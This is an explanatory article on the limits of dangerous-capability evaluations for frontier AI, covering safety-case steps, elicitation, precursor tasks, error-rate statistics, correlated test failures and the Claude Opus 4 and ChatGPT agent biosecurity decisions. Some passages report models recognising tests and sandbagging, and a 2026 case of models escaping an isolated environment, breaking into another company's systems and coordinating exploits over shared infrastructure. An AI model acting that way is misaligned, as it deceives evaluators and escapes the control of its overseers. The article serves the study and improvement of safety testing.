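# Can capability evaluations rule out dangerous abilities in frontier AI models, and how far can scaling go before danger appears?

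## What it means to rule out a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into a power company's network. Developers run these tests on their strongest models, usually before release. If a model scores below a level the developer set in advance, the developer may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This is called "ruling out" the capability, and companies often treat it as a reason to go ahead with release.

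### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Two of the newest in November 2026 were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Developers build such models in two stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns from a vast quantity of text to predict the next fragment from those before it. During post-training, the developer refines the network for particular kinds of work, such as following instructions or writing software. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

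Scaling means training with more computing power, more data and a bigger network. Larger models have generally been more capable, but developers cannot tell in advance which skills a given increase will bring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once compared such predictions to "a fun guessing game", as quoted in *Declare and Justify* (2024) by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training, which follows pretraining, according to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A test run before post-training is complete may therefore miss abilities that the finished model has.

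A capability evaluation measures what a model knows and can do, so testers try to get the model's best performance and, where they can, switch off its refusals. The more familiar kind of safety test measures a model's safeguards by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. Gray Swan, for instance, measures how often attempts to get round a model's safeguards on chemical weapons succeed, and reports a rate of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model could have that rate however much or little it knows about chemical weapons.

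### From a threat to a verdict

Suppose a developer has finished a model, M, and wants to know whether M could help an untrained person attack a water utility. The developer, model and scores are invented, but the steps follow the cyber risk template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint work of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Each step in the template has a side-claim that must be true before the next step follows.

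The developer begins with a threat scenario, which names an attacker, a method and a target. Here, a person with ordinary computing skills and no security training uses M to find and exploit a flaw in the control software of a regional water utility. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to pick the easiest scenarios that would still cause serious harm, since a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This reasoning requires the chosen scenario to be among the easiest, but an attack method that governments keep secret from the developer may be easier.

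The capability threshold, which comes next, is the level of ability at which the developer has committed to applying stronger safeguards. M crosses it if the untrained person, with M's help, performs as well as a junior security professional. The threshold is in the right place only if the risk becomes unacceptable at about that level and not well below it. No test of M can settle that, because it is a judgement about attackers, utilities and how much risk society should bear.

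The developer cannot safely test M on a real utility, so it chooses proxy tasks, which are safe and measurable stand-ins. It assembles 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To learn what a score means, the developer first asks people to try the exercises. Untrained people with a search engine solve 4 on average, and junior professionals solve 18. The developer sets the threshold at 12. This threshold is meaningful only if the exercises require what the real attack requires and the volunteers resemble real attackers, who may be more determined and have more time. Goemans and colleagues also worry that a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly.

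Then the testers try to bring out M's full ability, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give M a web browser and a code interpreter, and connect it to a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. They may also allow repeated attempts or fine-tune M, which means training it further on worked examples. Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until no failure looks accidental and further effort brings little improvement. The effort needed depends on the attacker. A modest amount may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but a state might have a private collection of software flaws that is better training material than anything the testers have. This step requires that no relevant attacker could get more out of M than the testers did. That condition also fails if M underperforms on purpose. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid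 Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release carried by AAP, notes that some models can already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour.

M solves 7 of the 40 exercises. The testers check the records for broken exercises and refusals, and consider how much chance could have affected the score. Because the threshold is 12, the developer writes that M is below it and safe to release.

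A developer with a score of 11 might prefer a more guarded verdict, like the one in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). For biological and chemical risks, the lab was "unable to rule out" that most of the models it examined fell in a warning band, the "yellow zone". It did not claim that the models were dangerous, and said that firmer claims would need more detailed work on the threats.

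### A model below the threshold may still be unsafe

The developer's last sentence about M made two claims. The first is that M is below the threshold, and the exercises provide evidence about this. The second is that a model below the threshold is safe to release. This depends on the world into which M is released, so it can be false even if the testers made no mistakes.

The threshold may be set in the wrong place. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives an example from biology in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Some developers use expert performance as the threshold: if a novice with the model stays well below expert level, they conclude that the model has not removed the obstacle to causing harm. The report notes that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. The right threshold also depends on the attacker. In *Substantive Frontier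 Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes harm as becoming feasible once an attacker's existing resources and what AI adds to them together reach a certain level. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person with no centrifuges, but a state that has them starts much closer to that level, so a threshold designed around a novice gives no assurance about the state.

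Harm may also come by a route that nobody tested. Goemans and colleagues concede that this could happen with attacks unlike any seen before, and propose monitoring the model after release, with a plan for taking it offline. They note that harm may happen before monitoring catches it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it cannot withdraw the model because other people have copies.

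Testers also tend to examine one model working alone. The Forum's report describes how an attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, and get past obstacles that defeat each of them. Running many copies of one model also raises the chance of success. If a single copy of M succeeds in one attack in a thousand, the probability of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Copies may also cooperate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to one timeline that Musheno cites, models in training had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier, and agents rebuilt the channel after OpenAI closed it.

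Finally, M may improve after the test. According to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), any argument from inability must include the premise that the system will stay incapable throughout its period of use, even as it learns or others modify it. Outsiders often find better prompts and tools within months of a release, so a verdict on M that was correct at the time of the test can become wrong even if nobody changes the weights.

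Testing a model just before release leaves a further gap, because the developer's own staff use it before the public does. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If a model could act on its own, or a spy could steal its weights, harm could occur before the test.

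### Why success proves more than failure

A model can do something if there is some way of using it that gets the thing done. One success is therefore enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, provided the testers make sure that the answer was not already in the training data. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and training that the testers tried. To rule the capability out, they also need an argument that the model would fail with everything else an attacker might try.

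A second paper by Barnett and Thiergart, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), illustrates the difference with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. On a public test called CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. Google researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding in a project named Naptime, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had used the 5% figure to rule out the skill would have been badly wrong. But that figure came from a test with almost no elicitation, so the case is better evidence that low-effort tests are unreliable than that testing in general is.

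A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability when the task is a precursor task, meaning one that any dangerous model must be able to do. For example, if every possible attack on the water utility requires the attacker to recognise a faulty piece of code, then a model that cannot recognise faulty code cannot carry out the attack. An exercise that merely resembles the attack gives no such guarantee, because a model could fail the exercise and still manage the attack in some other way.

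Precursor tasks also have practical advantages. They are usually easier than the dangerous task and safe to run, and testers can collect plenty of worked examples for fine-tuning. If M still cannot pick out an obvious flaw after fine-tuning, it could be dangerous only if the testers had missed a very large amount of its ability. However, precursor tests stop being useful early. Once a model can do the precursor, the developer learns only that one obstacle is gone, and needs a harder test.

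The logic is sound, but the weak point is the factual premise that every attack on the utility requires finding flaws in code. An attacker might telephone an employee and trick her into revealing a password, without looking at any code. A model that was very bad at finding such flaws but good at deception could help with that.

### What Barnett and Thiergart would have developers justify

*Declare and Justify* turns such premises into a checklist. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish judgements about an existing model, which testers can examine, from forecasts about the next model, which testers can only base on the current one. They also distinguish misuse by people from harm by an AI system acting on its own. To handle future models, developers typically look for precursor abilities, which should appear earlier in scaling than the dangerous ones, and stop when they find them. For this to work,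 a precursor must be more than a logical prerequisite for the dangerous ability. It must also appear early enough to give developers time to respond.

| Model | What must be true | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | The testers have considered every relevant threat | Possibly justifiable for misuse, with expert help; much harder for autonomous AI, which may notice threats that people do not |
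| Existing | A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous task | Potentially justifiable for misuse; unclear how to justify it for autonomous AI |
| Existing | The testers have drawn out the relevant ability | Possibly justifiable for misuse if testers have better access than users; currently unclear for autonomous AI |
| Future | The list of threats covers what the next models could do | Not justifiable at present for misuse; not feasible for autonomous AI |
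| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | The same difficulties as for existing models |
| Future | The dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursors | No rigorous justification at present |
| Future | The testers have drawn out the precursor abilities | The same difficulties as for existing models |
| Future | Enough extra computing power separates precursor from danger for a test to fall in between | No robust justification, since nobody can predict the size of the gap |
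| Future | Developers track everything that raises ability, including data and algorithms | Perhaps feasible, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

They want regulators to require a published list of these assumptions, with a justification for each and a review by outside experts. Development should stop if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. The second condition places the burden of proof on the developer, so a low score alone would not be enough to proceed.

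Public documentation fell short of this in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of that spring's most detailed reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026.

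The second paper concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do. Even this bound may not carry over to real attacks, because a model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set. With enough effort, tests could also assess misuse of an existing model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. This is easier if attackers have only restricted access, but testers can't count on it if the weights leak.

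Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached the limit, and a model might pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt. They also argue that tests cannot reliably forecast danger. A dangerous ability may follow its precursor before the next test is run, the two may appear together, or a breakthrough may improve both at once. Their position is strongest for autonomous systems, which might use abilities that no tester found. It is weaker for human misuse, where they accept that only the abilities people can elicit matter. Repeated failure by capable and varied teams makes an amateur less likely to succeed, though it never proves that amateurs will fail. Barnett and Thiergart's objection in the case of misuse is a practical one, since they think it extremely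 likely that the tests of 2024 overlooked important threats or elicited too little.

### The case for tests with a margin

The Frontier Model Forum's report is the fullest account of how testing could support decisions without proof, though the Forum's members sell the models in question, which is a reason to read it with some care. It describes three kinds of assessment, in rising order of cost. A relative assessment compares the new model with one that developers already consider safe. If the new model does consistently worse than a model that has been on sale for a year without trouble, days of automated testing may be enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill whose absence would stop the attack, and so relies on precursor reasoning. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a realistic version of the whole attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure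 the difference. This method does not assume that any one skill is indispensable, but it is expensive and still leaves out obstacles that real attackers face, such as obtaining materials.

The report limits how much elicitation is required. Testers should match what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their money, skill and alternatives, and should use versions of the model that rarely refuse. They should then leave "buffer room" for better techniques, or treat the result as valid for a limited time and test again. For M, a cautious developer might lower the threshold from 12 exercises to 9 and retest after six months. The Forum also favours testing a model further when in doubt, because missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test.

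The Forum's account of the limits is close to that of its critics. It says that experts may misidentify the bottleneck, that negative results from simulations should be treated with caution, and that there is no consensus on how to turn any of these results into an estimate of real-world risk. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, describing an "evaluation gap" between scores and real-world risk in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The Forum disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart about what to do given these limits. The Forum would have accountable executives decide on imperfect evidence, with a margin for error. Barnett and Thiergart would keep the tests and the conservative thresholds, add outside auditors with the same access as the developer, and avoid relying mainly on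 negative results.

A margin is only as reliable as the estimate of what the testers missed. The Forum's report suggests that when a model is a modest improvement on an earlier one, developers can sometimes base that estimate on the gains elicitation produced in the earlier model, but that a larger jump requires more extensive experiments. The method is therefore most dependable for models that differ little from their predecessors. When a model has a new kind of ability, developers have no earlier gain to extrapolate from, and a shift like the one from 5% to 71% would have exceeded any margin they were likely to choose.

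## How low the error rate of a test would have to be

Whether a margin is wide enough depends on how often the developer can accept a wrong result. A false negative is a model that has the dangerous ability but passes the test, and a false positive is a model that lacks the ability but is flagged as having it. The test's miss rate is the share of dangerous models that pass, and its sensitivity is the share that it catches, so a test with a miss rate of 5% has a sensitivity of 95%. Before a release, though, the developer mainly wants to know how likely a model that passed is to be dangerous.

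### From the miss rate to the remaining risk

Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a new model is dangerous. Let m be the miss rate and c the chance that a harmless model passes. A model may be dangerous and slip through, with probability pm, or harmless and pass, with probability (1 − p)c. The chance r that a model which passed is dangerous is therefore

r = pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous and that 90% of the harmless ones pass the test. Then 810 harmless models pass. If 8 dangerous models also pass, about 1% of the 818 models that passed are dangerous.

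A developer that has decided how large r may be can solve for the miss rate:

m = r(1 − p)c / (p(1 − r))

With r at 1% and c at 90%, the tolerable miss rate is about 8.2% if one new model in ten is dangerous, but about 0.9% if one in two is. The table gives more values and the remaining risk if the developer keeps using a test that misses 8.2% of dangerous models.

| Chance of danger before the test | Highest tolerable miss rate | Chance that a passing model is dangerous if the miss rate stays at 8.2% |
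|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 26.7% |

While models are far from being dangerous, even a poor test is good enough, because they are unlikely to have the dangerous ability it might miss. Each larger generation is more likely than the last to have that ability, so p rises, and a test that was adequate two generations ago may no longer be. The miss rate may also rise if stronger models are better at recognising a test and deliberately underperforming.

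People estimate p by judgement, based on how earlier models did and how fast abilities are growing, because no test measures it. A developer who puts p at 10% and a regulator who puts it at 50% can therefore agree on everything about a test and still disagree about whether a pass is reassuring.

The value of a pass depends on the ratio of m to c. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, illustrates this with invented figures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds only to two thirds. Both campaigns have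 the same miss rate, so readers can't work out how much a pass lowers the odds if a developer publishes only that rate.

### Where the tolerable risk comes from

The figure of 1% for r was arbitrary. Other industries derive such figures from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public may not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and regulators regard a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry.

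Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI developers start with a limit of this kind, map the ways a model could lead to the harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

A developer can also derive a tolerable miss rate from R, the highest acceptable yearly risk from a release. To do so, it must estimate h, the yearly chance that a dangerous model causes the harm if released as though it were safe. Then r can be at most R/h. The following numbers are only illustrative. Koessler and colleagues mention a company that might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If R is 0.01% and h is 1%, r can be at most 1%, and the table above applies. If society insisted on an R of 1 in a million instead, r could be at most 0.01%, and the tolerable miss rate at p = 10% would fall from 8.2% to about 0.08%.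 A yearly limit would also have to be divided among all the models released that year.

The weak point in this calculation is h, because there are few past incidents from which to estimate it. If the estimate is ten times too low, the calculated tolerable miss rate is about ten times too high. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions without determining them. Because estimates of h are unreliable, a miss rate calculated this way is useful mainly as an order of magnitude.

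### What a record of failures proves

Testers cannot observe a miss rate by testing a single model. They see only a list of attempts, all of them failures in the most reassuring case. If a model succeeds at a task with probability s on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for s gives the highest success rate consistent with those failures at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. In Kaur's example, no successes in 520 attempts puts the upper bound at 0.57%. Excluding a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. Testers can run far fewer attempts in a trial with human volunteers in a real laboratory.

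The bound applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools that the testers used. No number of extra attempts with GPT-4 Turbo's original scaffolding would have revealed what it could do with Naptime's. More generally, Kaur points out that if harmful cases are rare in the test but common in use, a test that finds no harm places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

The attempts must also be independent, but they often are not, because test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent prompts. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the last, has made only one attempt. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful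 cases and trials. None of the nine documents described how the trials depended on one another.

Developers may also be tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once the bound looks good enough. This invalidates an ordinary 95% bound, because somebody who looks often enough will eventually see a favourable result by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, and it remains valid whenever the developer stops. The idea comes from ecology, where a naturalist can judge how many species remain unseen by how often new ones still turn up. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than the Good-Turing estimator, the classical tool for this problem. But the guarantee requires test inputs that resemble real use, or that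 differ from it in a known way. A developer can arrange that for everyday coding, but it has no sample of real attackers' requests for help with biological weapons.

### Rare successes and repeated attempts

Even if a model fails all 3,000 attempts at a task, its success rate could be above zero but much below 0.1%, and a rate that low still matters when a model makes millions of attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular models answer billions of requests a day, and therefore looks for a way to predict rare failures before they occur.

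A request that a model refuses may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured this chance for thousands of requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used the ten riskiest requests in a small sample to predict the risk of the riskiest request in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time. The method improves on counting failures, but it assumes that both samples come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. Its forecasts would also be unreliable if a model behaved differently during the test.

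Repeated attempts matter even more when a task has several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a Google DeepMind test in which two early Gemini models had to reproduce a research paper in four stages. The testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each stage, and every attempt failed. At 97.5% confidence, these failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every stage. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row would be about 1 in 16,600, which looks very safe.

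How safe the model is depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, the test record is enough to keep the chance of completing the task below 1% for at least 169 attempts at individual stages, or 185 by a more exact calculation. If the model keeps its progress, the same record is enough for only 10 attempts. An AI agent that saves its files is closer to the second case, as is a criminal who can resume the next day. These figures assume that the model's chance of success at a stage never exceeds what the testers measured, regardless of what happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the calculation fails if some hidden condition makes every attempt in a campaign succeed together, and note that the test does not check for this.

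### How many dangerous models a test must catch

To show that a test has a low miss rate, testers must run it on models they already know to be dangerous and count how many it catches. If the test's true sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it catches) were only 95%, the chance of it catching all of n dangerous models would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So a developer needs 59 dangerous models, and the test must catch every one, to show a sensitivity of at least 95% at 95% confidence. Showing 99% sensitivity at the same confidence takes 299 models. A single miss raises the requirement for 95% sensitivity from 59 models to 93.

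By the table, a developer who puts p at 10% must show that the miss rate is below 8.2%, which requires catching 36 dangerous models out of 36. At p = 50%, the number rises to 329. Under the illustrative limit of 1 in a million per year, the developer would have to catch about 3,700 even at p = 10%.

Nobody has 59 frontier models that can help build a biological weapon, and by the time that many existed, it would be too late to work out how to detect the first one. Testers can use substitutes. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model that certainly has the ability, and reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Researchers can also train models to conceal a harmless skill and see whether testers find it, and some of these experiments have measured how often they do. Both methods assume that a future dangerous model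 would be about as easy to catch as the substitute.

Making many variants of a few models is cheaper, but the variants share weaknesses. If 60 variants came from six models, ten from each, and the correlation between variants of the same model were 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 32 independent models, by the correction that Kaur applies to prompts. That is too few to show even a 95% sensitivity.

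### Several tests with the same blind spot

A developer could try to lower the error rate by using more tests. Suppose it has five, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models, and it holds back any model that at least one test flags. If the tests err independently, a dangerous model gets past all five with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%, which is low enough for every row of the table.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all five tests miss the ability, such as the model sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) or all the testers relying on the same weak scaffold. The joint miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032, or about 5.03%, nearly all of it from the shared cause. A sixth test of the same kind would lower it to 5.01%, and a hundred more would not bring it below 5%.

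Engineers have long known about this problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, explains that a small common cause can account for most of the chance that two protective barriers fail together, and that duplicating a barrier does not make the copies independent. The remedy is to use barriers that depend on different physical signals, technologies or power supplies.

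*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated. The paper covers training methods that make models behave well and sets evaluations aside, but one of its recommendations applies to evaluations too. A less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the others. In the example of the five tests, adding a sixth that misses 40% of dangerous models but is immune to the shared cause of failure would cut the joint miss rate from 5.03% to about 2%. Examining a model's internal workings might provide such a test for sandbagging, provided that the model could not disguise those too.

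AI systems' failures can be strongly correlated in practice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs of AI agents. When both agents ran on the same model, one failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Using models from different companies reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it. The experiment measured ordinary task failures rather than missed dangers, so its figures do not apply directly to tests for dangerous capabilities. They are still a reason for caution when developers let copies of one model write the tests, run them and grade the answers.

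### How far past the threshold a model must be

A model barely over the threshold is harder to catch than one far beyond it, but so far m has been the same for every dangerous model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this difference.

They place all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe, and assume that there are tests for successive levels of it. At each level the tests have a detection rate k, which measures how readily they reveal that the AI system has reached that level. Tests above the system's true level always come back negative, so there are no false positives. The estimate of danger is the highest level at which any test comes back positive, which makes it a lower bound on the true level.

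If the detection rate k is the same everywhere, the chance that the estimate stays below the threshold when the system is a distance d beyond it is e^(−kd). If k varies, the integral of k from the threshold to the system's true level replaces kd. With k = 2, testers miss 82% of systems that are 0.1 units past the threshold, 14% of those one unit past it, and almost none of those five units past it.

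This gives a way to size the safety buffer that the Frontier Model Forum recommends. With k = 2, a developer who wants to miss no more than 8.2% of systems at the dangerous level must set the alarm 1.25 units below that level. Reducing the miss rate to 0.9% requires a buffer of 2.35 units. The buffer must therefore be wider when p is higher or testing is weaker.

Bova and colleagues used invented numbers to explore the effect of uneven testing. They set the threshold at 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. A fairly weak but consistent set of tests then has less than a 10% chance of failing to detect that the system has crossed the threshold by the time it reaches level 10. If the detection rate collapses beyond level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested region, the chance exceeds 80%, however good the tests at lower levels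 are.

In these simulations, testing can fail in two ways. The estimate may fall further behind the truth as systems improve, or testers may not notice that a system has crossed the threshold until long afterwards. Competition can cause both failures. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under market pressure. The estimates are accurate for years, which builds confidence, but become badly wrong just past the threshold. Concentrating all the tests at the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because nobody would then see the danger approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

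The model helps us reason about tests but does not measure how well they work. Real dangers do not lie on a single scale, real tests give false alarms, and Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from the published results of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models. Even without the model's simplifications, a miss rate means little unless the developer also states how dangerous the missed models would be.

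### The cost of false alarms

A developer could avoid all misses by failing every model, so how low a miss rate is worth aiming for also depends on the harm done by false positives, which delay useful products and divert safety staff from real problems. Kaur expresses the trade-off as a ratio L, the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from delaying a harmless one. Release is justified when the odds of danger after the test are no higher than 1 to L. Accepting r = 1% therefore means treating an unsafe release as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That ratio may be reasonable for a model that helps with petty fraud, but it is hard to defend for one that could help start a pandemic. A ratio of 10,000 for the pandemic case would reduce the tolerable miss rate at p = 10% to about 0.08%.

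Some false alarms are avoidable because they come from crude statistics. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical procedure for certifying AI systems that relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that gives safe but loose bounds. It acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough but cannot obtain a certificate. If a model has no failures in 520 trials, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 5.4%, while the exact calculation puts it at 0.57%. To certify a failure rate below 1%, a developer would need about 15,000 clean trials with Hoeffding's inequality and 299 with the exact calculation.

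False alarms can also reduce safety. When only 2% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 92% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, more than four out of five alarms will be false. People who see this will start to explain alarms away, and Bova and colleagues list such motivated dismissal among the barriers to effective testing. Dismissing alarms becomes more harmful as p rises, because more of them are real.

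Retesting flagged models lets more dangerous ones through if a pass on the second test overrides the first result. Suppose that both tests miss 5% of dangerous models and pass 90% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Retesting cuts the share of harmless models held back from 10% to 1%, but raises the overall miss rate from 5% to 9.75%. If 10% of the tested models are dangerous, the chance that a released model is dangerous rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. A developer can avoid this by requiring much stronger evidence to clear a flagged model than to flag it, or by making the response to an alarm less drastic. If an alarm leads to extra safeguards rather than cancellation, false positives do less harm, so the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging models.

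## Biological weapons: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and a trial in a real laboratory

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could help someone build a biological weapon, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI made the same choice in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. Until then, companies had argued that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help with a bioweapon. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, published by Transformer early that year, describes this argument and quotes AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that arguments of this kind would fail within a year. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped using it to rule out that their models could help novices build biological weapons.

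### Two decisions taken without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company moves up a level when a model reaches the matching capability threshold. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* recounts that the company pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had suitable safeguards. A model crosses the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme.

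Anthropic set out its reasoning in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which show that a model is above it, are harder to run because they usually need human volunteers. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 fell short of ASL-4. It could neither rule out ASL-3 nor show that the model had reached it, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic later explained that these included measures aimed narrowly at requests about such weapons. It judged that Sonnet 4 was below ASL-3 and released it without the ASL-3 safeguards.

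OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this. The company applied the label anyway, for the first time to any of its products, according to Fortune (2025). Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it. OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

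*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof. But OpenAI's reasoning about small steps also applies to its earlier models. If no single improvement marks when a model crosses the threshold, an earlier model that OpenAI released without these safeguards may already have crossed it.

### What the tests on paper measured

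Both companies compared their models with people, mostly using written questions. The table lists the main tests, each with either the level the developer set in advance or the human scores it used for comparison.

| Developer | Test | Level for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Virology questions with images | Average expert: 22.1% | Opus 4 above it, but so was the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
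| Anthropic | 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on at least 27 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both beat experts on 17 |
| Anthropic | Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Opus 4 reached it on three |
| Anthropic | Two long virology tasks, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | Opus 4: 83% and 72%; Sonnet 4: 55% and 63.5% |
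| Anthropic | Planning trial with volunteers | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | Opus 4: 2.53 times; Sonnet 4: 1.70 times |
| OpenAI | 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Average human: 40% | ChatGPT agent above it, but so was the older GPT-4o |
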